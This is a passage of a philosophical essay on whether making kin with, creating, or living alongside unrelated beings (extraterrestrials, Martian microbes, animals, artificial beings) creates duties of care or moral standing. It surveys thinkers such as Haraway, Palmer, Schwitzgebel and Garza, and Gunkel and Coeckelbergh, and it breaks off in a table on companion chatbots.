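Wilson traces the phrase "making kin" to Donna Haraway, an American scholar of science and feminism. Her slogan in *Staying with the Trouble* (2016) is "Make Kin Not Babies!" She wants people to form lasting ties with other humans and other species, and to have fewer children. In a 2019 interview, she described kinship as a tie that people can't abandon when it becomes inconvenient. It also holds in both directions, so that if I have a dog, the dog has me.

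Haraway ends her book with a story about five generations of people called Camille. They live in small communities where some children are born to be partners of endangered animals. The first Camille receives genes from monarch butterflies and grows up to protect them along their migration routes. The Camilles spend their lives looking after the butterflies, even though the butterflies haven't agreed to anything and owe them nothing.

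Haraway justifies stretching the word "kin" by saying that "all earthlings are kin in the deepest sense", which would leave out the extraterrestrial and the Martian microbe. But her argument doesn't need common descent. Camille is bound to the monarchs because her community took responsibility for them and because they are in danger. People could take responsibility for an unrelated being in the same way.

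Kim TallBear, a citizen of the Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate, a Dakota nation, is more wary of people who choose their own relatives. In *Native American DNA* (2013) she argued that a genetic test can't show that someone belongs to a tribe. Tribes have their own citizenship rules, many of which require a documented ancestor, and their members know one another through families. She told an interviewer the next year that belonging depends on who claims you as well as on what you claim.

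TallBear's later essay *Making Love and Relations Beyond Settler Sex and Family* (2018) describes what the United States did to Dakota kinship. In the nineteenth century, the government divided tribal land into private plots and pressed people to live on them as married couples with their children. Dakota children had grown up with many adults responsible for them, most of whom were treated as outsiders under this arrangement. TallBear wants people to think of relatives as those they maintain good relations with, not as people they possess. Her account would allow a newcomer to become kin, but only if its new relatives accepted it and kept behaving as relatives.

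### When only one side declares it

If a man writes to a stranger telling her that he is now her brother, she doesn't become his sister, and she owes him nothing. Kinship declared by only one side may therefore seem to bind nobody.

The adopted baby shows that this goes too far, because her new parents must care for her even though she has declared nothing. A one-sided declaration can bind only the person who makes it. The family that took in the extraterrestrial could commit themselves to feeding and sheltering it, but they couldn't decide that it now owed them obedience, or stop it from leaving when a rescue ship came. Their neighbours wouldn't become its uncles and aunts unless the neighbours accepted it too, or followed a custom, like adoption, that already settled the matter.

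Some declarations of kinship don't seem to bind even the person who makes them. If a woman calls a boulder her sister on Monday and has forgotten it by Friday, most people would say she has wronged nobody. But a couple who adopt a child and send her back after a year have wronged her badly. The child needed them and had come to rely on them, whereas the boulder lost nothing. If this explains the difference, declaring a being to be kin can increase what we owe it only if things can already go well or badly for it.

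Kite would reject the example of the boulder. On her account, a stone is already a relative, whether or not anyone declares it one, and the woman has insulted an ancestor. Kite and the sceptic disagree about what stones are like, but both could accept that people can't create a duty to a thing just by calling it kin.

An artificial being raises a further difficulty because its makers could program it to accept kinship. It might answer to "daughter" and say it was happy to have a family. An adopted ten-year-old who says the same could have said no. We would learn very little from the artificial being's agreement unless its makers had left it equally free to refuse.

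### Away from land and ancestors

Many of these practices belong to particular places. Lewis and colleagues write that people learn to live well in a territory through ceremonies, stories and languages, and they find it hard to say how websites and intelligent machines fit into the land that their nations claim. Someone might conclude that the practices stop making sense elsewhere. Severt Young Bear, a Lakota singer, said of the *huŋká* ceremony that "there is a right and wrong way". If a software company in California held one for its chatbot, the chatbot would not join a circle of Lakota relatives, and there might be nobody present to tell the company what it had got wrong.

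That is a good objection to borrowing the practices, but it doesn't show that the people they belong to can't change them. Cree speakers had to fit the record player into their grammar when it arrived, and Goulet had kin terms ready for an AI as soon as Pechawis asked. Some of the dinner guests would have stopped him. Cree or other Native people argued about each of these cases, which were theirs to argue about.

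If an extraterrestrial landed in Yorkshire, the farmer who found it could make it kin through customs he or she already knew, such as adoption, godparenthood and always laying a place for someone at the table. The visitor would have no ancestors in the churchyard, but neither do many of the people who live there. Over time it could get to know the lanes, the weather and the neighbours.

The Martian microbes would never come to live with us. Humans would be the newcomers on Mars, where they would have no ancestors and know no protocol. Deloria's self-discipline would still make sense there.

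### Relatives who have owners

People have often used the language of family for those they owned. The Latin word *familia* included the household's slaves. Slaveholders in the American South spoke of their "family, white and black", and called older enslaved people "uncle" and "aunt" while keeping the right to sell them.

When Sahlins lectured in Michigan in 2011, someone in the audience asked whether "mutuality of being" also described a master and a slave. Shryock reports that Sahlins said they could not have the kind of mutual being that kinship presupposes. He was surely right, but his definition of kinship doesn't explain why. The fortunes of a master and a slave can be as closely bound together as those of two brothers. Their relationship is so unlike brotherhood because the master has nearly all the power. Alessandra Gribaldo, in *A Reflection on the Gendered Implications of What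 Kinship Is*, thinks the dispute between Sahlins and Shapiro has left questions of power like this one undertheorized.

Lewis worries more about the word "tool". He told Garcia that people who see AI as a tool needn't think of it as a product of human effort, which allows those who build and use it to shift responsibility onto the machine. Calling AI a "brother" seems to make this even easier. Nobody blames a hammer for a broken window, but we do blame adults for what they do, and we don't usually hold their brothers responsible. If a company's software wrongly refused someone a loan, the company might try to avoid blame by describing the software as an independent member of the family. A small child would be a better comparison, because the parents have to answer for any damage the child does.

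People who call an artificial companion kin can also forget that a company owns it. Someone who has talked to one every evening for two years may think of it as a sister, but the company can still change its character overnight or raise the price of talking to it. This wrongs only the customer if the companion has no interests, but if it does have interests, calling it a sister doesn't protect them.

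People who call an unrelated being their kin can still be sincere, and we can judge whether they are by what they give up in doing so. A man who gives away his possessions at a *huŋká* shows that he means it, and parents who adopt give up the freedom to walk away. The makers of the artificial being might call it their daughter on the day they first switched it on, but if they could still sell it the next morning, they would be treating it as property.

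## Does making a being, or making it dependent, create a duty of care?

If the makers sold the artificial being, they could stop calling it their daughter, but they would still have made it. If it needs things, it needs them because of what they did. This relation doesn't require a common ancestor or any time spent together. Most people think it matters for a newborn baby, whose parents have to look after it partly because they brought it into the world helpless.

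### Causing a child and accepting one

On the causal account of parental duty, whoever brings a needy being into existence must provide for it. Libertarians usually deny that anyone may force us to help a stranger, so they have to explain why the law may force parents to feed a child. *What Is the Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations* (2026) defends the causal account on the ground that parents create a peril by bringing into existence a child who will die if nobody looks after it. Similarly, a man who knocks someone into a river has to pull her out, even if bystanders may walk on.

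The comparison isn't exact. The woman was safe until the man knocked her in, but the baby didn't exist until its parents conceived it, so they haven't made it worse off. A causal theorist therefore needs more than the principle that we must repair the harm we do. She also needs the principle that we must meet needs we have created, even if creating them harmed nobody.

On the voluntary account, parents owe their children care because they have accepted the role of parent. Adoption is the best example. Adoptive parents become parents by taking on the role, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* notes. *Voluntarism and Adoption* argues from adoption that parental duties in general arise this way. Kennedy reaches the same view in *Willing Mothers* by considering artificial wombs, which could weaken the link between procreation and parenthood.

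The causal account has trouble because many people help to cause a child's existence, including the fertility doctor and the friend who introduced the parents, but nobody expects the friend to support the child. Baron (2020), in *A lost cause?*, argues that any causal theory must meet three criteria, and that trying to meet them all creates dilemmas that may have no solution. The voluntary account avoids holding the friend responsible, but it lets some people off too easily, such as the man whose contraception failed.

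Perhaps the two accounts explain different duties. People who cause a baby to exist must make sure someone looks after it, which they can do by finding adopters. People who accept the role of parent must look after the child themselves. This would explain why a sperm donor who goes through a clinic can leave the child's care to others, while a man who abandons a pregnant girlfriend can't assume someone else will step in.

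A company could build an artificial being with needs and announce beforehand that it accepted no parental role. On the voluntary account, the company would then have no special obligation to the being, while on the causal account the announcement would change nothing. The causal account seems closer to the truth, because the being would need just as much help after the announcement as without it.

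### Palmer on wild and domestic animals

The philosopher Clare Palmer (2011) applies similar reasoning to animals. She holds that we owe "something special" to someone we create who needs us in order to thrive, and to someone whose interests we set back. The first principle covers the baby, and the second covers the woman in the river.

Palmer (2015), in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, starts by distinguishing harming an animal, which makes its situation worse than it would have been without us, from merely failing to improve its situation. Palmer thinks we have a general duty not to harm sentient animals but no general duty to help them.

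Our actions can still create special obligations to help. People have bred sheep and dogs that can't manage alone, just as parents bring a dependent child into the world. Palmer concludes that we have special obligations to care for animals whose dependence we have deliberately created, especially if we also harmed them, such as by capturing them in the wild. She calls animals "truly wild" if nobody has selectively bred, trapped or confined them and they still live fairly independently of people. In her view, we may free such an animal from a snowdrift or give it water in a drought, but we do nothing wrong if we leave it alone.

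Palmer's account, like Callicott's contract with domestic animals, explains why a farmer has to feed his sheep in winter but not the deer on the hill. Unlike Callicott's, it doesn't require the sheep's ancestors to have agreed to anything.

Palmer also has to explain why we should help distant people. She accepts that a theory with no duties to help anyone seems incomplete, since it would let us leave a child to drown in a shallow pond. She appeals to the social and economic connections between almost all human beings, which benefit some people and cause suffering to others. But someone who sees a child drowning doesn't need to know whether the two of them are connected in this way, and would have to wade in even if the child came from an island that had never had contact with the rest of the world.

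The stranded extraterrestrial is in the same position as that child. We neither made it nor caused its accident, and our economies have never been connected. On Palmer's view, its hosts may feed it but have no duty to. If that seems wrong, we should accept some general duty to help, and it is then hard to deny that we owe it to wild animals too. Palmer can't reply that such a duty would demand too much of us, because she says her position doesn't rest on that objection.

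Some of Palmer's critics take this route. Faria (2015), in *Disentangling Obligations of Assistance*, points out that most animals live in the wild and that we could prevent or relieve some of their suffering. *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition* (2016) argues that Palmer's own arguments support a graded view, on which we have weak duties to help wild animals and stronger ones as our relations with them become closer. This view keeps the most convincing part of Palmer's theory, that the farmer owes his sheep more than he owes the deer, without implying that he owes the deer no help.

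### Dependence in the ethics of care

Engster reaches conclusions close to Palmer's from within the ethics of care. He begins with what humans owe one another. We all want to survive and avoid pain, and none of us could have grown up without care. When we need help, we implicitly claim that people who can help should do so. To be consistent, we must accept that we should help others when we can, unless doing so would seriously endanger us, damage our long-term well-being or prevent us from looking after those who already depend on us.

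Engster thinks this argument applies only to our own species, because other animals don't necessarily depend on human care to survive and develop. In his view, we owe them sympathy and must not hurt them without good reason. If we pass a cat drowning in a pond, he thinks we should hold out a stick but have no duty to.

Engster thinks the cat's claim becomes a duty if we have made the cat dependent on us. Someone who keeps a cat shut in a city flat is responsible for everything it needs. A farmer with a barn cat may only have to put out water in hot weather and give it somewhere warm to sleep in winter. Engster condemns factory farms by the same reasoning, because people make billions of animals dependent on them and then deprive the animals of space, exercise and a clean place to live.

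Engster says that we contradict ourselves if we create a need, recognise that meeting it would be good and then refuse to meet it. That isn't quite right, because a woman who locks up her dog without food can consistently admit that food would be good for it. She is cruel, and she is worse than a neighbour who fails to notice the dog, because she put it where it couldn't feed itself.

His reason for stopping at our species is also open to question. A drowning man who shouts for help would want an extraterrestrial standing on the bank to pull him out, and he would think badly of it if it watched him sink. The principle behind his shout seems to be that anyone who can easily save someone in trouble should do so. If we accept that principle, we also have to help the extraterrestrial when it is in trouble, and we probably have to help the cat too.

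Spaić and Vojnović (2025), in *Nonhuman Animal Ethics*, propose a duty of care that doesn't depend on who caused the need. They start from the common feeling that we have a stronger duty to care for beings who can't care for themselves. Their argument has four steps:

1. Science and our own dealings with animals teach us that many animals are conscious and respond to care.
2. We feel concern for animals near us that are helpless, much as we do for helpless people.
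3. When we reflect on these feelings, we judge that helping was good and that walking away was wrong.
4. When we imagine animals further away, we have similar feelings and recognise similar duties.

They conclude that we should look after animals to the extent that the animals can't look after themselves and we can help. They speak of dependence rather than vulnerability because almost every wild animal is vulnerable to predators, and a duty to protect all of them would be far too broad.

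Basing the duty on dependence instead of vulnerability probably doesn't narrow it enough. Spaić and Vojnović say that to depend on someone is to rely on that person's help for an adequate quality of life. A pet rabbit relies on its owner, but a wild rabbit with a broken leg doesn't rely on anybody, and they want to include wounded wild animals. If needing help is enough to make the wild rabbit dependent, then starving deer and a great many others are dependent too. The real limit on the duty is how much we can do, and that would also limit a duty based on vulnerability.

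The second step also relies on feelings that the photograph experiments suggest are weaker for animals less like us. Spaić and Vojnović say that reason and imagination must support these feelings, which helps. But if we aren't moved by a crab slowly drying out, that isn't evidence that it can't suffer.

### A stray dog, a felled wood and a snowdrift

Suppose a hungry stray dog turns up in a village. Its great-grandmother was a pet whose owner left her by the roadside. On Palmer's view, people created this problem by breeding dogs to depend on them and then abandoning one. But the owner may be dead, and the villagers did neither. Palmer raises the same difficulty about a sick feral cat and accepts that it is often unclear who has to help. On Engster's principle, the villagers' only reason to help is sympathy, unless we count them as part of a society that breeds dogs and fails to control what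 happens to them. For Spaić and Vojnović, the dog's inability to look after itself and the villagers' ability to help are enough to create a duty of care.

Suppose a company fells a wood and leaves the dormice in it without food or nests. Palmer would say that the company owed the dormice no help before the felling, because they were truly wild, but that it now owes them help, perhaps by moving them to another wood, because it has set back their interests. Engster's principle also applies if the felling has left them unable to survive without people. Spaić and Vojnović hold that we have an indirect responsibility for habitats because dependent animals need them, and that this responsibility is stronger if we damaged the habitat ourselves.

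Climate change makes this kind of case much more common. Palmer accepts that it may give us special obligations to many wild animals, but thinks these are weaker than our obligations to animals we have bred to depend on us, because the effects on a particular animal are harder to identify and predict, and nobody intended them. She adds that there is no point in offering help that won't work. These are good reasons to be unsure what to do, but if we knew that our emissions had dried up a particular pond, the frogs in it would have as strong a claim on us as the dormice do.

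Finally, suppose a deer gets stuck in a snowdrift during an ordinary winter storm. Palmer thinks a passing walker may leave it there. Engster would presumably say that the walker should help if she can, though she has no strict duty. Spaić and Vojnović would require her to help if she can. Nobody caused the deer's need, so any duty has to come from the need itself and the walker's ability to meet it.

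The extraterrestrial would be like the deer if its engine had failed, because we would have had no part in its trouble. It would be like the dormice if it had hit a piece of one of our old satellites, because we would have stranded it. Whoever left the satellite in orbit would then have a special obligation to help, even though the visitor would be equally hungry in both cases.

### What makers owe

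In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that an artificial being would deserve similar moral consideration to a human if it could reason about as well as a human and feel joy and suffering as a human does. They reason that differences in material or origin don't matter unless they affect the being's psychology or social relationships. They also argue that its makers would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because the makers are responsible for its existence and many of its features.

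The second kind of responsibility goes beyond what most parents have. Parents can't set their baby's usual level of happiness, but the makers of an artificial being might be able to, and they might also decide how likely it is to enjoy its work or get on with others. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that makers must not choose features that doom the being to pointless misery, and must either support it or send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life.

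Makers have been compared to parents, employers and gods. The comparison with employers is usually too weak, because an employee agreed to take the job and can survive without it. The comparison with gods fits someone who runs a simulated world with conscious inhabitants, since she could send them disasters or bring them back from the dead. But some philosophers deny that a god owes its creatures special care. Satta discusses Murphy's argument that creation is "merely a causal relationship", neither social nor between equals, and so gives a perfect being no duty to love what it creates. Inequality is a poor reason to deny that makers have a duty, though. A newborn is not its parents' equal either, and they have to look after it largely because it is helpless.

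In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) extend the argument to artificial life, which includes software simulations, robots and organisms built in laboratories. They point out that artificial beings, like children and pets, don't agree in advance to be vulnerable. Some artificial beings, such as xenobots, are related to us, because researchers build these tiny living machines from frog cells. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel's argument applies to both xenobots and robots because it rests on what the makers did.

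Making something, like declaring it kin, can add to what we owe it only if it has interests. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel say that creators have special obligations to creations that already deserve moral consideration for their own sake. An engineer who builds a car causes it to need petrol, but she doesn't owe it any, because the car has no interests.

As with the Martian microbe, philosophers disagree about whether a living thing that feels nothing can have interests. A biologist who built a living microbe from chemicals might have a duty to keep it fed if it can have interests, but she could discard it if it can't.

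The makers of our artificial being can't tell whether it has interests. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend against making beings whose moral status is unclear. If the makers built it anyway, they have more reason than anyone else to find out what it needs, because they took the risk. They shouldn't delete it to avoid an awkward question, or give it features that would cause great suffering if it can feel.

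### "You owe your life to me"

A maker might reply that the being has no grounds for complaint, because without her it wouldn't exist. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a mind like ours that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects, the owner tells it to be grateful for the time it has had.

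They compare the owner with a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily for eight years. The couple then decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him, and since they can't easily find anyone else to take him, they kill him painlessly. They say they would never have had him if they had known they would have to keep paying. Nobody would accept this excuse. Their son may owe them gratitude, but giving him life didn't give them the right to take it back, just as saving a patient doesn't give a surgeon the right to kill him two years later.

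Schwitzgebel and Garza are less sure about a steer that lives happily on a hillside and wouldn't have existed if the rancher hadn't planned to kill it for meat. Engster also leaves room for disagreement about such animals, though he insists that whoever raises them must treat them well while they live. But if the steer has an interest in going on living, the rancher's original plan doesn't remove that interest. Even if he has given the steer a good life, he could still let it live longer.

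The reply is more persuasive when the hardship is part of the design. Suppose engineers can build either of two beings, one cheerful and the other usually miserable but still glad to be alive. If they build the miserable one, it can't say that they should have made it cheerful, because the cheerful one would have been somebody else. We can still criticise the engineers for choosing the worse life over the better one. Once the miserable being exists, it needs help, and if the engineers can improve its mood, their earlier choice doesn't excuse them from doing so.

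### If the makers are gone

This kind of duty falls mainly on whoever made the being or made it dependent, but it extends somewhat further. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people who buy an artificial being and start it up, or adopt it from someone else, take on similar responsibilities. Citizens who knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm such beings share responsibility for the harm. Engster likewise puts primary responsibility for factory farms on those who run and work in them, secondary responsibility on their customers, and a more general responsibility on societies that allow and subsidise them.

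*On Our Moral Entanglements with Wild Animals* (O'Brien, 2023) discusses Milburn's view that humans as a group owe domestic animals positive duties because of the relationship that domestication created. This view can explain why we would owe care to a stray dog, even though no single person made dogs dependent. It doesn't explain as easily why someone who has never kept a pet or eaten meat should share these duties. She may have benefited from domestication indirectly, but we don't usually owe something in return for every benefit we happen to receive.

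If the company that built the artificial being went bankrupt, other people would still have a reason to help the being, assuming it could suffer. An orphan's neighbours didn't cause her to exist, but they can't leave her to starve. Their duty comes from her need and their ability to meet it, and they may share that duty through taxes or find her a new family. Because her parents brought her into existence, they had to act first and couldn't hand her over to the neighbours whenever they liked.

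We didn't make the Martian microbe, and as long as we leave it alone, we haven't made it depend on us. Even if it has interests, it is in the same position as Palmer's truly wild animals. We might owe it amends if a contaminated spacecraft harmed it, but until then, neither creation nor dependence gives us a duty to look after it.

We could create a duty of care by trying to help. Suppose we followed McKay's suggestion and warmed Mars so that its microbes could spread, using machines that had to keep running. After a few centuries the microbes might cover whole valleys and be unable to survive the old cold. If microbes have interests, we couldn't then switch off the machines to save money and claim that we owed the microbes nothing.

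## Can social practice by itself give a being moral standing?

Making or adopting a being seems to add to what we owe it only if it already counts for its own sake. If microbes have no interests, for example, nobody on Mars would owe it to them to keep running the machines that keep them alive. Some philosophers reverse this order and think a being comes to count through the way people meet it, name it and live with it. On their view, social practice can create moral standing as well as build on it.

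### Names, houses and words

In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) describe the usual way of thinking about moral standing, which they call the properties approach. We decide that some property, such as sentience, is enough for standing, check whether a being has it, and if so, conclude that the being has standing. They think people actually start by treating a being they meet as someone or as something, and afterwards find properties that justify the treatment.

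A 2014 paper on animals uses names and places as examples of how social practice affects the way people regard an animal. A child who has named a lamb finds it much harder to eat. An animal that lives in the house tends to count as a "who", while one that lives in a shed is more likely to count as a "what".

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reach this view in different ways. Levinas thought we are responsible for other people before we understand them, and Gunkel asks whether this responsibility could extend to animals and robots. Coeckelbergh focuses more on language and technology. He thinks that by the time someone asks whether a machine matters, she has already learned the word "machine" and how people around her treat machines. He also thinks statements about moral status can be performative, meaning they help bring about what they state, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married.

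On the strongest version of this view, moral standing is something like money. A banknote is worth ten pounds because people treat it as worth ten pounds, not because of anything in the paper, yet no one person can decide that it is worth fifty. Coeckelbergh similarly holds that once people have established a being's moral status, it becomes a social fact that individuals can't change at will. If he is right, a being with no ancestors and no detectable mind could gain standing by coming to share people's lives.

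### The case against properties

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh give three main reasons for abandoning the properties approach: philosophers disagree about which property matters, nobody can verify inner states such as sentience in another being, and people have used lists of properties to exclude and abuse other people.

Disagreement about properties doesn't show that moral standing depends on something else. Doctors once disagreed about whether cholera spread through bad air or dirty water, and one side was right. Relations raise the same difficulty, because someone still has to say whether having a name is enough for standing, or whether the being must also live in the house, do useful work or answer when people speak to it.

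Uncertainty about inner states isn't a good reason to ignore them either. Suppose a demolition crew hear a noise in a condemned building and can't tell whether anyone is inside. They should stop and look, because it matters whether someone is there. It would be odd for the foreman to ask how the crew feel about the building instead, just because he can't see inside. Most of us can tell when a friend is in pain, even though, as the philosopher John Danaher points out, we have no direct access to other humans' minds either.

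Gunkel and Coeckelbergh borrow Kant's idea that we know things only as they appear to us, and they conclude that whatever we say about a being's inner nature is our projection. But evidence can correct our projections. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little anaesthetic, partly because they thought newborns hardly felt pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had much smaller stress responses and fewer complications. Surgeons gradually changed their practice. The babies had already had names, cots and loving parents, so the surgeons had learned something about the babies that they hadn't learned from those relations.

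Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are more convincing when they say that the way we treat a being affects the properties we find in it. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) found that people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards attributed less of a mind to the animal it came from than people who expected to eat fruit did. The people expecting meat seem to have decided how to treat the animal first and found reasons later. But most of us would call this a bias, and it is only a bias if the animal's mind doesn't depend on whether we plan to eat it.

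Other critics think the relational view relies on properties without its defenders noticing. Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that how we relate to a being depends on what it is like. Sven Nyholm accepts that we seldom work out a being's properties before we respond to it, but he thinks its mental properties still help determine which responses are appropriate. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties, only to treat them as they appear to us within a relation. This doesn't fully answer Nyholm's point, because horses feel fear before Midgley's rider learns to recognise it, even if she needs years with them to do so.

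Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, asks whether any plausible theory of standing can avoid referring to minds. He begins with Danaher's theory that anything which behaves much like a being with accepted moral standing should get the same standing. Against this, he imagines a copy of a human that behaves exactly as she does because a chip inside it lists every situation she could meet and her response to each. If a boulder were about to crush one or the other, nearly everyone would save the human. Danaher can reply that he counts the workings of the brain as behaviour, and that the copy has nothing like a brain.

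Köhler imagines a robot whose "brain" consists of all the adults on Earth, each with a phone and instructions to call other people the way a neuron signals to other neurons. People who think this system has no mind would switch it off to save a human life, but those who became convinced that it had one would face a dilemma. Köhler concludes that our judgements about moral standing follow our judgements about minds, and that both Danaher's theory and relational theories need assumptions about minds to be plausible.

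A relationalist could object that nobody has lived with these imaginary creatures. If a man had been married to the copy for thirty years, he might well save it from the boulder. But if he then learned about the chip, he would probably feel that he had spent those years alone.

The history of exclusion is the most serious of the three reasons, since people defended slavery by claiming that slaves lacked reason. The claim was false, and opponents of slavery said so. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed out that Southern states punished slaves for crimes and so acknowledged that they were moral, intellectual and responsible beings. He was appealing to properties that slaveholders already knew slaves had. Slavery was also a social practice, in which owners named their slaves and often kept them in the house. Its history therefore counts against basing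 moral standing on social practice at least as much as it counts against basing it on properties such as reason.

### Practices that leave someone out

In *Is it time for robot rights?*, Müller (2021) summarizes the relational argument this way: if I feel responsible for a thing, it has moral status, and I feel responsible for robots, so robots have moral status. He replies that by the same reasoning his pencils have moral status, since he likes nice pencils and expects people to treat them with care. Pencils wouldn't gain moral status even if a whole society worshipped them. Visitors should respect that society's customs, but they needn't believe that pencils count for their own sake, just as they needn't accept a society's view that red-haired women don't count.

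Müller calls this reconstruction "nasty", and it is a little unfair, because on Coeckelbergh's view one man's fondness for pencils doesn't create a social fact. But a stable, widely shared practice can still be terrible. A whole society might treat its slaves as tools, for example. If standing comes only from practice, these slaves have none, and their owners don't wrong them. Anyone who later freed them would change what people owed them but wouldn't be correcting a mistake. Müller complains that the relational view doesn't allow for moral error or progress.

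Gunkel and Coeckelbergh name Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio among the critics who raise this worry. They reply that rejecting absolute standards doesn't mean having no standards. They quote Robert Scott, a scholar of rhetoric, who takes relativism to mean that people have to establish standards cooperatively and keep renewing them. They also think their approach helps to expose the power behind old exclusions. This is a reasonable account of how people settle standards, but slaveholders also settled standards cooperatively among themselves while excluding the people they enslaved. Anyone who objects that the enslaved people should have taken part needs a reason for including them that doesn't depend on their already being included.

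A better reply is that no real society has only one practice. Slaves treated one another as people, and abolitionists treated them as people too, so critics of the law could appeal to these practices. Similarly, we can ask a family that adores its dog why it cares so little about pigs. This kind of criticism works well when people are inconsistent. But it doesn't establish whether the family should treat pigs better or the dog worse, and most of us think there is a right answer.

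Danaher fears that the relational view could make people more complacent about animals. People could say they needn't care about the cows in the fields because they haven't named them or invited them indoors. In their 2014 paper, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh said that their analysis was not itself a recommendation to treat farm animals more personally, since they wanted to change the question people ask. Danaher finds this a little disingenuous, because people ask about moral standing to find out whether they are treating someone wrongly. He also sees no need to choose between the relational view and one based on a being's properties, since having a name or living in a house can be one of those properties.

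In *Thinking unwise*, Barrow similarly complains that Gunkel's approach of judging each case by its relation to us gives too little guidance about what to do. He adds that it keeps humans at the centre, because humans do the judging. This second objection is weaker than it sounds, because humans also judge who is sentient without making anyone sentient. The problem with a purely practice-based view is that it makes moral standing itself depend on human judgement.

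Gunkel, drawing on Levinas, can explain why a slaveholder does wrong whatever his neighbours do, but the explanation implies that practice doesn't create the slave's standing. He and Coeckelbergh write that we are already "called upon and obligated" to respond before we know what a being is. If so, the slaveholder does wrong by ignoring the call, and the obligation exists before anyone has responded. We would also need to know why a slave calls on us and a pencil doesn't, and the obvious answer is that the slave has a life that can go well or badly.

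### Standing made to order

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. Nearly everyone described the shapes as living beings, usually people. Since simple moving shapes are enough to make us see someone, companies can design products that have this effect.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026), a paper on conversational AI, cites an experiment in which Ali Ladak and colleagues asked 1,163 people about different imaginary AIs. People were more inclined to give an AI moral consideration if it had a physical body, behaved helpfully, made its own decisions or expressed emotion. Pasandi and Pasandi take this as support for a relational approach. But a manufacturer could give an AI most of these features, or convincing imitations of them. If social practice created moral standing, the manufacturer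 could therefore create it through design and advertising. Likewise, an egg producer could reduce hens' standing by not naming them and keeping visitors out of the sheds.

Relationalists can say that they are well placed to criticise this, because they study how language and technology shape our view of other beings. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, for example, object that industrial farming defines animals as raw material. But defining a hen as raw material is presumably wrong because she is more than that. Similarly, a customer who complains that a chatbot manipulated her into thinking it loved her means that it didn't love her. Her complaint would be just as good even if she and millions of others had gone on treating the chatbot as a loving friend.

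### Metz and the capacity for community

Thaddeus Metz's theory of moral status centres on relations, but actual practice does not determine which beings have it. *An African Theory of Moral Status* (2012) draws on ideas of community from southern Africa and elsewhere on the continent. For Metz, communal relations combine identity with solidarity. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as a "we" and pursue shared goals, and they show solidarity when they help one another and care about one another's wellbeing.

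A being can take part in such relations by identifying with others and caring about them, or by being someone others can identify with and care about. Metz gives full moral status to beings that can take part in both ways, and partial status to those that can do so only in the second way. An owner can shut a slave out of every community, but the slave keeps full status because he could still take part in one, and the owner's practice is wrong because it denies him that.

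On Metz's account, a stranded extraterrestrial from a social species would have full moral status even before anyone found it. One from a solitary species, unable to care about anybody, would probably have partial status, because we could care about it. The Martian microbe would probably have none. People could protect it, but solidarity in Metz's sense includes sympathy, and a microbe seems to have nothing to sympathise with. The artificial being's status would depend on whether it could care about people, or whether its life could go better or worse for it. Its makers would still have to find this out, and teaching it to say "we" would not help them do so.

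Metz has in mind relations with human beings, so his theory includes fewer unfamiliar beings than it first appears to. Suppose an extraterrestrial lived so slowly that each of its thoughts took a century. No human could share a goal with it or notice that it was in distress, though another slow creature could. It would be strange if it lacked moral standing only because we live too fast. Metz could count a capacity for community with any being, but his theory would then look even more like a property-based account.

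### Delon and the beings we can wrong

Someone who slashes a painting wrongs the people who care about it, not the painting. Delon builds his account in *Relational nonhuman personhood* on this distinction. A directed duty is one we owe to someone, so if we fail in it, we wrong her and she has a complaint against us. For Delon, a person is a being to whom others owe directed duties. She needn't be able to owe any in return, so babies can be persons, and he thinks his cat is one too.

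Delon also thinks that persons and their communities make each other what they are. He borrows the idea of person-space from the philosopher Marya Schechtman. Person-space is the social world in which people bring up children, make friends, work and mourn the dead. Schechtman is reluctant to include real dogs in it. Delon argues that dogs, cows and many other domestic animals already live in it and need a place in it to live well.

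Delon's view sounds practice-based, but he holds that a relation bears on a being's moral standing only if it affects which good things are available to that being and are good for it. A society of pencil-worshippers therefore couldn't turn a pencil into a person, because nothing is good for a pencil. Slaves, by contrast, were persons whom their society failed to recognise. Delon acknowledges that oppressed people have often won recognition by appealing to characteristics they share with everyone else, and that a theory based only on relations might put those gains at risk.

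Delon also considers persons who seem to have no community. A hermit is easy to include, because other people brought him up. Someone who had never lived in society would be harder to include, but Delon thinks that if a shared social life would be good for her, we owe her what we owe any person. Whales may have a person-space of their own, and belonging to it could be enough for us to recognise them as persons.

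By that reasoning, an extraterrestrial that had grown up with friends and teachers on its own planet would be a person when it landed. A solitary one might not be, but Delon doesn't think personhood is the only kind of moral standing, so we might still have to consider its suffering. The microbe has no place in any person-space, and whether it has even the more basic kind of standing depends on whether it has interests. The artificial being could be a person if things can be good for it and life among people is one of those things, but including it in our social life wouldn't make this true.

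Delon's treatment of wild animals is harder to accept. He thinks many wild mammals and birds do better without us and so may not be persons. A fox could then have lower standing than a dog with a similar mind, because the dog flourishes among people. Delon can reply that severe suffering sometimes outweighs a person's claims, whoever suffers. But it seems simpler to say that the fox and the dog have the same standing, and we owe the dog more because of what people have done with dogs.

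### A framework for companion chatbots

Pasandi and Pasandi try to turn the relational approach into rules for AI. They sort people's dealings with AI systems into four tiers:

| Kind of dealing | Example | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Search engine | Ordinary product safety |
| Instrumental relation | Recommendation system | Tell users how the system adapts to them |
| Affective relation | Chatbot that remembers users and mirrors their emotions | Answer for the attachment the design encourages |
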